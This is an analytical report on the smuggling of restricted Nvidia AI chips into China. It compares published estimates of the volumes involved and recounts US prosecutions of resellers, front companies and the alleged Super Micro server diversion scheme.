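By mid-2024 the market was much larger. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and contacted 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11 sellers, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. One seller said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Another described an order of 2,000 chips worth $103 million.

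The Information traced a still larger order, which Grunewald and Fist (2025) describe in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. A company in eastern China was willing to pay $120 million for about 2,400 H100s. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a shell company there, with a website and an e-mail address. The broker also rented space in a Malaysian data centre. The chips stayed there for some weeks in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them, and then went to China.

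Researchers disagree about how much extra such buyers paid. Grunewald and Fist wrote that smuggled chips were not substantially more expensive than legal ones in the United States. Epoch AI puts resale prices at up to 1.5 to 2 times what server makers charge. The $103 million and $120 million orders both work out to about $50,000 a chip, roughly double the price Epoch AI uses for an H100 from a server maker. These two orders therefore fit Epoch AI's account better.

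Demand rose again in April 2025, when US officials stopped sales of the H20. More than $1 billion worth of smuggled Nvidia chips reached China over the next three months, according to a Financial Times investigation reported in Ars Technica's *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (2025). One reseller, Gate of the Era, reportedly handled almost $400 million of this. The B200 was the most sought-after model.

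### Who bought them

Reporters have learned much more about sellers than buyers. Six people told The Information that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, was training its next major model on thousands of Blackwell chips, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*. Nvidia or its partners had installed and tested the servers containing the chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Dealers then allegedly took the servers apart, moved them through customs under false pretences and rebuilt them in China.

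Another AI company, Moonshot AI, rents restricted Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, according to Chinese financing documents described in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). The distributor had bought the servers from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

Government records show some smaller purchases. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, worth $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The chips were usually one item in a contract worth millions of dollars, and the sellers were often regional firms that Nvidia had not authorised.

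Some of the contracts gave ordinary purposes for the chips. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* describes a state telecommunications institute that bought four A100s for a "communications management platform". Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely. Neither example proves smuggling, because the A100 and A800 were both once legal to sell in China and a reseller could still have had old stock.

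C4ADS also searched trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, that would be about 500 chips. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, so it would have missed servers that smugglers declared as something else. Its figures are good evidence of particular routes and buyers, but they cannot be scaled up into a national total.

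### The estimates for 2023 and 2024

In October 2023 Grunewald and Aird expected hundreds of restricted chips to reach China that year, with a 95 per cent range of 25 to 5,000. A CNAS paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist from the same month said the number was "likely in the hundreds, but plausibly in the low thousands". Both estimates were based on little data.

Grunewald and Aird's forecasts were much too low if later estimates are even roughly right. They thought smugglers aiming for large quantities could bring about 5,500 chips into China in 2025, with a 95 per cent range of 150 to 200,000. The two later estimates for 2025 have medians of 216,000 and 280,000.

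Grunewald and Fist estimated in June 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate near 140,000. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to produce a range of results.

Their main scenario is a market of many small dealers, and the calculation is short:

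Chips per year = number of vendors × chips per vendor per month × 12

The estimate assumes 38 to 150 vendors, about half to double the roughly 70 that the Wall Street Journal had counted. The researchers' own search of Chinese websites had found a similar number. Each vendor is assumed to sell 17 to 1,000 chips a month. Middle values of 75 vendors and 130 chips a month give 117,000 chips a year, close to the published median. The lowest values give fewer than 8,000 chips a year, and the highest give 1.8 million.

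Most of this spread comes from sales per vendor, where the highest value is 59 times the lowest, compared with four times for the number of vendors. Sales per vendor is also the input with the weakest evidence. In the news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected, vendors sold an average of about 200 chips a year, or 17 a month, and they used this as the bottom of their range. If it were the true average, 75 vendors would have sold only about 15,000 chips. They set the rest of the range higher because of the single orders for 2,000 chips or more, and because the largest smugglers may have escaped notice. This is reasonable, but they also accept that reporters are more likely to hear about big orders, which would make the typical vendor look larger than it is.

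A separate scenario covers cloud companies that order directly from Nvidia or server makers and divert part of what they buy. Grunewald and Fist assumed that one to ten such companies each ordered 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverted 40 to 99 per cent of them. They gave a 75 per cent chance that only the small dealers mattered in 2024, a 20 per cent chance that both routes did, and a 5 per cent chance that their whole framework was wrong. Including the cloud companies therefore mainly raises the top of the estimated range.

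The online advertisements provide a rough check. Grunewald and Fist found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. Applying those averages to every listing gives just under 100,000 chips. But most sellers may not have had that many, and several could have advertised the same stock or chips they did not have. Grunewald and Fist treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists, and they are too unreliable to show much more than that.

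They are less careful with the evidence from Singapore, which accounted for 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. They argue that local demand could not explain this share, but Nvidia assigns revenue by the customer's billing address and says it ships almost all of these goods to other countries. They also write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, although under their own model that is only more likely than not.

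### Epoch AI's two methods

Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026. It reasoned that every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so it estimated the total separately at each of these two points.

For the diversion estimate, Epoch AI listed the known allegations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up 89 per cent of that computing power, so the total depends heavily on what happened in them. The Super Micro server case accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and the chips that Nvidia could not find when it checked the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed account for about 111,000. Grunewald reported in November 2026 that Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips. Without the Megaspeed chips, the allegations would come to about 171,000 H100-equivalents.

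Epoch AI's simulation allows for some of this. It assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 Megaspeed chips did. It also reduces the total, typically by a fifth, in case the reports are inaccurate.

It then scales the result up to account for undiscovered cases. Epoch AI assumes that about 25 per cent of diverted computing power has been discovered, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent (a footnote gives 60 per cent as the upper end). There is no direct evidence for this rate, so Epoch AI drew on detection rates for other offences, which it gives as 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud. If the known cases brought 200,000 H100-equivalents to China, the true total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 2 million at a rate of 10 per cent.

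The diversion estimate has a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

For the resale estimate, Epoch AI adapted Grunewald and Fist's model of dealers. It kept their range for the number of dealers in 2024 but widened it to 20 to 200 for 2025, because fewer reporters had counted dealers that year. It also allowed for a much higher sales rate per dealer during the months without H20s, so that the model could include dealers as large as Gate of the Era. Finally, it added chips that Chinese companies import without a dealer, which it estimated at about 18 per cent of the total. The result is a median of about 700,000 and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

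Epoch AI averaged the two sets of simulated results, giving more weight to diversion, and reached a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The lower bound is higher than that of either method's own range, mostly because averaging usually pairs a very low result from one method with a higher one from the other. This higher lower bound would be a real gain in precision if the two methods had unrelated errors, but they use some of the same news reports.

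For the same reason, I would not lean on Epoch AI's statement that the true total is "almost certain" to be above 300,000.

 Its diversion method alone leaves a 5 per cent chance that the total is below 180,000.

### The figures in common units

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives its own estimate for 2025, using a simulation similar to Grunewald and Fist's. The median was 240,000 H100-equivalents until prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges in March 2026. That single case raised it by 30 per cent, to 312,000.

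The table gives medians, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets. The conversions are Epoch AI's.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
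| Financial Times | April–July 2025 | about 24,000 | about 44,000 |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

For 2025, Epoch AI's median estimate is 30 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips but 54 per cent higher in computing power, measured in H100-equivalents. The gap is wider in computing power because Epoch AI assumed that about half the smuggled chips were Blackwells.

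The Financial Times figure is a reported minimum for one period, not an estimate of the whole market. At that rate, about 176,000 H100-equivalents would reach China in a year, little more than a third of Epoch AI's median for 2025. Either the newspaper missed most of the trade or Epoch AI's median is too high.

### Double counting and undetected cases

Adding up all the reports would count some chips twice. The Financial Times found that Super Micro servers were popular on the Chinese black market, and some of them may be the same servers that prosecutors later described. The Financial Times's $1 billion total already includes Gate of the Era's $400 million. Several brokers in Epoch AI's list appear under both diversion and resale, which is one reason Epoch AI averaged the results of the two methods instead of adding them.

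Undetected smuggling, by contrast, makes the known cases fall short of the true total. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. A researcher with serial numbers could remove the double counting, which in any case cannot exceed the reported total, whereas undetected smuggling could.

In late 2026, The Information reported that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, had helped to arrange shipments of about 240,000 restricted chips to China, worth at least $7.5 billion, according to two people who know her. (She is not related to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.) The shipments would equal 240,000 H100-equivalents if every chip were an H100, and 600,000 if every chip were a B200. If the report is accurate, a single network moved about half as many chips as Epoch AI's central estimate for all smugglers to the end of 2025. But Grunewald notes that it is unclear how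 far these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's purchases, so adding them to the earlier allegations could count some chips twice.

### Legal imports and Chinese production

ChinaTalk also estimated how much computing power China had obtained in other ways.

| Source | H100-equivalents, median | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
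| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

On these figures, China has received about as much computing power from smugglers as from legal imports. Legal imports would make up a much larger share if measured by number of chips, because the roughly 1.5 million H20s that China bought legally count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's conversion makes its smuggling total slightly too high, because it treats all the chips smuggled in 2024 as H100s or H200s. With Epoch AI's conversion for that year, the total would be about 415,000 H100-equivalents.

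Replacing ChinaTalk's figure with Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 puts smuggled chips at about a third of the computing power physically in China. The share would be 18 per cent at the low end of Epoch AI's range and 54 per cent at the high end.

Huawei's Ascend processors make up more than three-quarters of the "Chinese chips" row, and many of them may contain dies from TSMC. Grunewald and Fist cite reports that TSMC made between 2 and 3 million such dies, enough for 750,000 to 1.1 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors. Some apparently domestic production may therefore depend on another alleged breach of the controls.

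Smuggled chips may also be less useful than one would expect from their number. Nvidia does not service them, and ChinaTalk was unsure how well other engineers could keep a large cluster running. But the smuggled chips include many of the most powerful in China, which Chinese companies could not buy legally.

Legal imports were slow to catch up after the United States opened H200 sales to China in December 2025. Grunewald estimated in November 2026 that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China. That estimate may be low, because the $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products that Nvidia sold in its third quarter would amount to 96,000 chips at $25,000 each.

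### What Nvidia has said

On 17 May 2025 Jensen Huang told Bloomberg News in Taipei that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion", Fortune reported. He pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons. He also said that customers knew the rules and monitored themselves, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Sees No Evidence of AI Chip Diversion Into China* (2025).

There was already a good deal of evidence by then. Several newspapers had interviewed smugglers the year before, and in February 2025 Singapore had charged three people with fraud over servers that the media linked to Nvidia chips. The point about weight was not persuasive either, because although the largest Grace Blackwell systems hold 72 graphics processors, Nvidia's chips also go into servers that hold eight, which DeepSeek's suppliers reportedly preferred.

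In March 2026, days after the Super Micro charges, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks cited Huang's remark in a letter about Nvidia's export licences, according to a news report republished by Senator Jim Banks (2026).

Nvidia has also described smuggling as "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips provide only about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so the description is defensible for Nvidia's own business. But the same chips could provide a third of China's AI computing power, which makes it a misleading way to judge the export controls.

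Huang changed his position before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He told senators that, to his regret, he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In his prepared text, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. He added that Nvidia had developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone.

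## Resellers and front companies in the United States

A company in Texas can buy Nvidia chips from a warehouse in North Carolina without either side needing an export licence, because the chips stay in the country. The seller may still break the law if it knows that the buyer will send the chips on to China. Since August 2025 federal prosecutors have brought five cases over AI chips that allegedly went to China through US resellers and front companies. The best documented is Operation Gatekeeper in Houston, in which one reseller pleaded guilty and two other men deny the charges.

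### Hsu's orders from Lenovo

Alan Hao Hsu founded Hao Global, near Houston, in November 2014. The company was inactive for ten years. In October 2024 it started using a vacant office suite to buy AI chips, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. It agreed to buy 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s for $160,815,000, or about $22,900 a chip, according to court papers described in Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025).

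The $160 million in the headlines is therefore the value of what Hsu ordered. Investigators said that about $50 million worth reached China and that they had stopped about $100 million more. At Hsu's average price, $50 million would buy about 2,200 chips, roughly 0.5 per cent of Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling to the end of 2025.

The supplier was Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina, according to The Wire China, a news magazine that matched court papers with company records. In October 2024, Hsu placed his first order, for 60 baseboards at $10.8 million. Baseboards are circuit boards that each connect up to eight of the chips. He told Lenovo's compliance team that the user was in the United States, but the buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in November and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

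The second buyer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company. It wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 2,400 chips. This time he said the user was an AI company in Thailand, which could then have received the chips without a licence. BIS agents detained the first 32 baseboards in Atlanta in February because the shipping information was wrong, according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*.

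Hsu kept buying after agents detained his goods. On 14 March, a few weeks after the detention, Hao Global booked another collection from its supplier's distribution centre, and the goods were in a New York warehouse the next day. Nobody has explained publicly why he could still do this. The agents may have wanted to see where the next shipment went.

More than $50 million of the money came from China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Much of it passed through accounts in other Asian countries.

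Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities on 10 October 2025, and the court unsealed the case on 8 December. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, called it the first conviction for diverting AI chips. Hsu faces up to 10 years in prison, half the maximum under the Export Control Reform Act, and could lose his American citizenship. His company could be fined up to twice the gross gain from the crime. In late January 2026, *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas, still listed 18 February as the sentencing date. There appears to be no public report of a sentence since then.

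### The labelling work in New Jersey

After the Atlanta detention, Hsu's chips went through warehouses around New York City, where prosecutors allege that Fanyue Gong's workers disguised them. Gong, a Chinese citizen living in Brooklyn, ran a small business that provided computer services to internet cafes, supermarkets and karaoke bars.

The case against Gong comes from a U.S. Department of Justice criminal complaint, an agent's sworn statement of the reasons for an arrest, which gives only the government's side. According to the complaint, Gong recruited workers through a group chat called "stick labels in warehouses". They covered Nvidia's name and barcodes with labels for "Sandkyan", a brand that agents believe does not exist. One worker told agents he had done this for Gong four or five times, for cash or a cheque. He said Gong never told him why, but he suspected that "it was not a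 good thing".

A New York shipping company then declared that goods were "adapters" that needed no licence and were going to Canada. The declarations listed a Colorado company as the exporter. When agents visited its address, they found a shared office where nobody had heard of it. Another set of papers listed Fortune Global as the final recipient.

Agents heard about the New Jersey warehouse on 10 May 2025. Their source is not public. That day they interviewed a representative of the logistics company that leased it, who said 14 pallets were waiting there and another 26 were on their way. Two days later an undercover agent entered the warehouse and asked a worker, in Mandarin, why he was changing the labels. The worker said it was for "export purposes" and that they had better not discuss the problems. On 13 May agents took the goods away.

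The warehouse had other sources of chips besides Hsu. Agents found an invoice for 100 H200s that named an Australian company as the buyer, and shipping papers from a retailer in Massachusetts. Prosecutors say Fortune Global's scheme began in November 2023, almost a year before Hsu's first order, so it probably had earlier suppliers.

### The payment to recover the chips

Fortune Global's associates did not know the government had their chips. They thought the undercover agent had stolen the chips and offered him $1 million to return them, provided they could inspect them first. The *Criminal Complaint* against Benlin Yuan, by BIS agent Tyler Fox (2025), describes what followed.

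Yuan, a Canadian citizen born in China, headed Asiacom Americas, the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing data-centre company. On 21 May a senior employee of the parent company added him to a group chat about recovering the equipment. Yuan supplied the names of six inspectors, at least four of whom worked for him. On 27 May the inspectors opened every box while agents watched, and the $1 million arrived in an account that the government had set up. Three lorries came the next morning, and BIS agents openly detained the goods. The goods were worth about $30.3 million and included 91 H200 baseboards, enough for 728 chips.

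According to the complaint, an associate of Fortune Global messaged Yuan on 23 May, asking him to make sure that the inspectors did not say where the goods were going or mention "[our] end in China". Yuan replied "Alright". After the detention, his colleagues drafted a false purchase history in which Asiacom was the customer. They admitted in their notes that one firm in the supposed chain was "actually a shell company" that would not survive scrutiny by BIS.

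Yuan's other messages are more ambiguous. On 28 May he asked what Fortune Global had to do with the goods, and said the company needed to work out its answer "based on the facts". On 7 June he warned that manipulating the documents would be "quite obvious". Fox reads this as concern that the story would not hold up, but a defence lawyer could present it as reluctance to lie.

Yuan joined eight days after agents had first removed the chips, so nothing he did about that shipment could have got it to China. This may also help him with a jury, but it is not a legal defence to a conspiracy charge, which requires an agreement but does not require that it succeed. The First Circuit upheld Chitron's conspiracy convictions on similar reasoning.

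Prosecutors also accuse Yuan over a second shipment, of 85 Nvidia A100 chips worth about $663,000. In late May one of his employees told agents that the chips were being stored in Asiacom's Virginia office. The employee was told to remove the Nvidia labels, did so, and gave them to the agents. He understood that Yuan thought the replacement labels would look suspicious and did not want them put on. Agents followed the pallet to New Jersey, where its papers listed a destination in Germany. After the agents' visit, the destination on the papers was changed to Taiwan. BIS detained the chips in June.

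### The dispute over White House records

Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty. Gong is charged with conspiracy to smuggle, which carries up to 10 years in prison, and Yuan with conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act, which carries up to 20. When the Justice Department announced the case, it named no defendant from Fortune Global and did not charge Shengda, a Shenzhen company. The Wire China identified Shengda as Fortune Global's likely owner, based on a website registration and a supplier's filings.

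The government's decision to allow some H200 sales to China, announced on the same day as the charges, complicated the prosecution. In June 2026 a Houston judge ordered prosecutors to give the defence unpublished White House communications about that policy. Prosecutors said the papers were privileged, but the judge had indicated that he would dismiss the case if they withheld them, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). The defendants are almost certainly Gong and Yuan, who were awaiting a jury trial in the same court.

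On 15 June, the judge, Kenneth Hoyt, withdrew his demand for White House records. He accepted that prosecutors had met their duty to disclose evidence without them, and he postponed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

The new policy is a weak legal defence because liability depends on whether the chips needed a licence on the day they left. In 2025 they did, and H200s still do. Elly Rostoum, a former National Security Council official, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department had to enforce the law as it stood at the time, whatever the White House decided later. But the policy could influence a jury, because prosecutors have to explain why it was dangerous to send China a chip that the president has since agreed to sell there.

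### A property company in Tampa

The Florida case involves fewer chips and a less plausible buyer, Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never handled a property transaction. Prosecutors say the company's owners, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, used it to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The indictment also names Jing Chen, a Chinese citizen in Tampa on a student visa, and Brian Raymond, whose electronics company in Alabama allegedly supplied the chips. Agents arrested all four in November 2025.

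The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes four exports. The first two allegedly took 400 A100s, equal in computing power to about 128 H100s, to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 separate H200s. The department has not said how agents learned of them. The group allegedly received more than $3.89 million from China.

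All four defendants are charged with conspiring to export illegally and to launder money. Ho is also charged over all four exports, Raymond over two, and Li and Chen over one each. Ho faces nine further counts of money laundering and Raymond seven.

Raymond's position is unusual because he was a supplier. Lenovo says that Hsu deceived it, whereas prosecutors say that Raymond knew where the chips were going. They will have to prove that he knew, because selling chips to an odd customer in Florida is not in itself a crime.

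### Three other cases

The earliest of the five cases began in California in August 2025, when agents arrested Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang. The two Chinese citizens ran ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte founded soon after the first chip rule. The Justice Department said that ALX had made at least 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The declared recipients did not seem to be paying for the goods, and ALX instead received money from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. Agents searched the office and found messages on the defendants' phones about sending chips through Malaysia to avoid US law.

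In 2026 prosecutors charged three more people, English, Kelly and Zheng, over the alleged smuggling of AI chips to China.

Greg Lui's case is the largest of the five by alleged value. Lui owned Earthmade Computer, a server reseller near Los Angeles. Agents arrested him on 1 October 2026 on charges of conspiracy to break the export laws, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) says he used false paperwork to send servers to China through third countries. An FBI official quoted there said Lui had allegedly sold to "the Chinese government", but no buyer has been named publicly.

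*Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that two shipping companies based in Malaysia paid Earthmade over $176 million between January and October 2024. Shipping companies normally charge for moving goods and don't pay for the goods themselves, so the payments alone are suspicious. In one alleged deal, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them shipped to Kuala Lumpur. An alleged accomplice later told an official in Malaysia that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China.

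Kovar dates the scheme to 2023 to 2024, but the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reports in *突发，38岁CEO 走私英伟达GPU被抓，涉案超20亿* (2026) that the indictment covers about October 2023 to at least August 2026. The longer period fits better with Phoenix's list of chips, which includes the GeForce RTX 5090, a gaming card that only went on sale in 2025. The shorter period may cover just the main purchases.

The table gives the latest stage of each defendant's case that an announcement or news report confirms. Some cases may have progressed since the dates shown.

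| Defendant | Case | Latest confirmed stage |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Hao Hsu | Gatekeeper, Texas | Pleaded guilty, October 2025; no sentence reported |
| Hao Global | Gatekeeper, Texas | Pleaded guilty, October 2025; no sentence reported |
| Fanyue Gong | Gatekeeper, Texas | Pleaded not guilty; trial apparently postponed, June 2026 |
| Benlin Yuan | Gatekeeper, Texas | Pleaded not guilty; trial apparently postponed, June 2026 |
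| Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li, Jing Chen | Janford Realtor, Florida | Indicted and arrested, November 2025 |
| Chuan Geng, Shiwei Yang | ALX Solutions, California | Charged and arrested, August 2025 |
| English, Kelly, Zheng | Separate case | Charged, 2026 |
| Greg Lui | Earthmade Computer, California | Indicted, September 2026; arrested, October 2026 |

### How the schemes worked

In the four cases with published details, a small American company bought the chips or servers with money from abroad. The goods then left the United States under papers that hid what they were, who would use them or where they were going. Most went through Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand before reaching China, though Gong's alleged shipments went through Canada.

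Wu and Wei had run Chitron in much the same way, buying through an American office and shipping through Hong Kong. But Chitron spent a decade building up its trade, while Hao Global went from dormant to placing a $10.8 million order within weeks. This was possible because AI chips are so valuable. One baseboard of eight chips cost Hsu about $180,000, so a few pallets can hold millions of dollars' worth.

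Prosecutors can also use the false papers that got the goods out of the country as evidence that the exporter knew the shipment was illegal. An exporter who believed it was legal would have little reason to label an H200 an adapter.

### What the suppliers asked

Lenovo asked Hsu who would use the chips, and he lied. The company told The Wire China that the deal was "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer who had falsified his identity and paperwork, and that it had cooperated fully with the authorities. The court papers do not suggest that Lenovo took part in the scheme.

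They do raise the question of how carefully Lenovo checked. Hao Global had no trading history, and anyone who visited its address would have found an empty office. Ganjei said the company had "virtually no assets or resources", according to KEDT (2025). Erich Grunewald, whose smuggling estimates appear above, asked whether Lenovo should have done better checks. He pointed out that Nvidia could do everything right and still lose track of its chips if the server maker did not.

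Cree had made a similar mistake in 2013, when it accepted a false answer about where Shih's chips would go. In both cases the seller relied on the word of the person with the most reason to lie. Asking for the name of the final user is only useful if the seller contacts that user, or at least checks that it has a data centre for the servers.

Prosecutors say Lui gave manufacturers false information about users and destinations. According to Phoenix, the indictment also lists five uncharged co-conspirators, including a sales manager at an American server maker. If that is right, the false information may have deceived the manufacturer's compliance staff while a colleague in sales knew the truth.

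### How agents found out

Routine export controls caught some of the shipments. The misdescribed boards in Atlanta are the clearest example, and export records helped investigators trace ALX's shipments. The New Jersey warehouse came to light through a tip from someone who, Grunewald told The Wire China, acted "out of the goodness of their heart". The A100s in Virginia came to light through an employee.

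None of the published accounts credits a server maker with alerting the authorities, although the FBI thanked unnamed private companies for their help in Lui's case.

Much of the hardware had already left the country by the time agents stepped in. Hsu's first 480 chips shipped without incident three months before the Atlanta detention, and prosecutors say the Florida group completed two exports before anyone stopped a third. Lui was arrested almost two years after the last of the $176 million in payments from Malaysia.

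## The Super Micro server case

Federal prosecutors in New York have charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the Californian server maker Super Micro Computer in 1993 and was on its board when agents arrested him on 19 March 2026. Fortune (2026) described him as a close confidant of the chief executive, Charles Liang. Alan Hsu, by contrast, was an outsider who lied to Lenovo about his customers.

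Prosecutors accuse Liaw of helping to sell servers with Nvidia chips to Chinese customers through a company in Southeast Asia that posed as the buyer. He has pleaded not guilty. One co-defendant has pleaded guilty, and two others are fugitives.

### The orders through "Company-1"

Prosecutors charged Liaw with Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in Super Micro's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor they call a broker and "fixer". They say the scheme began around October 2023, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. BIS rewrote its chip thresholds that October.

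The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes how the sales allegedly worked. Liaw and Chang told executives of a firm identified only as "Company-1" to order servers as if for the firm's own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. In encrypted messages, the group discussed how many servers Company-1 should order and where in China to send them.

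The paperwork named Company-1 as the final user. The department did not identify Company-1 or its country, but a genuine buyer in Malaysia, for example, needed no licence at the time. For servers assembled in the United States, prosecutors can rely on the re-export theory that BIS used against Applied Materials.

### How much went to China

The Justice Department said in March that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. News reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the value of the diverted servers, as International Business Times' *Nvidia's Huang Said 'Diversion Is Not Acceptable.'* (2026) does.

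The $510 million figure is about a fifth of the larger one, but it is a minimum and covers only a few weeks, so the other four-fifths did not necessarily stay in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI assumed in its estimate that between half and all of the servers reached China. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren treated $510 million as the size of the whole scheme, which is probably too low.

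Greg Lui allegedly paid about $280,000 per server in one of his deals. At that price, $510 million would buy roughly 1,800 servers and $2.5 billion nearly 9,000. Servers with B200s cost more, so the actual number of servers is probably lower.

### The holds, the audits and the dummies

As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases, which suggested that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. One auditor was away at entertainment paid for by Company-1 while Sun supplied photos and videos of the servers, according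 to a CNN story carried by KION.

The servers in those pictures were allegedly non-working replicas of Super Micro's machines. Prosecutors say the group set up thousands of them where Company-1 claimed to be storing its purchases, including for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025. By then, the $510 million worth of servers had been gone for about three months.

In December 2025 the Commerce Department carried out its own end-use check. Sun and another broker had prepared some of the same dummies in a warehouse that Company-1 rented. They allegedly used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers on the dummies, then packed them in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed the two brokers. Sun also allegedly made false statements about the servers to the Commerce officer. The Justice Department called this an attempt to pass the inspection and did not say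 whether it worked.

One inspection with an unpublished result is weak evidence about American chip controls in general, although The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* calls the scene the most precise image yet of how they work in practice. Prosecutors also have video of a defendant doing the staging, which is better evidence of intent than they have in most export cases.

### Why a count of serial numbers can pass

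An inspector checking stock usually starts by comparing the seller's list of serial numbers with the labels in the warehouse. A complete match shows only that the labels are there, because someone can put a server's label on an empty case after the server has left. Counting boxes is weaker evidence, because it does not show that the right labels are present.

Storage makes the deception easier because even a real server draws no power, gives off no heat and doesn't respond over a network while it is in a sealed box. In a working data centre, a replica would soon be obvious. Thousands of boxed AI servers should still raise questions, because they lose value quickly and earn nothing while unused.

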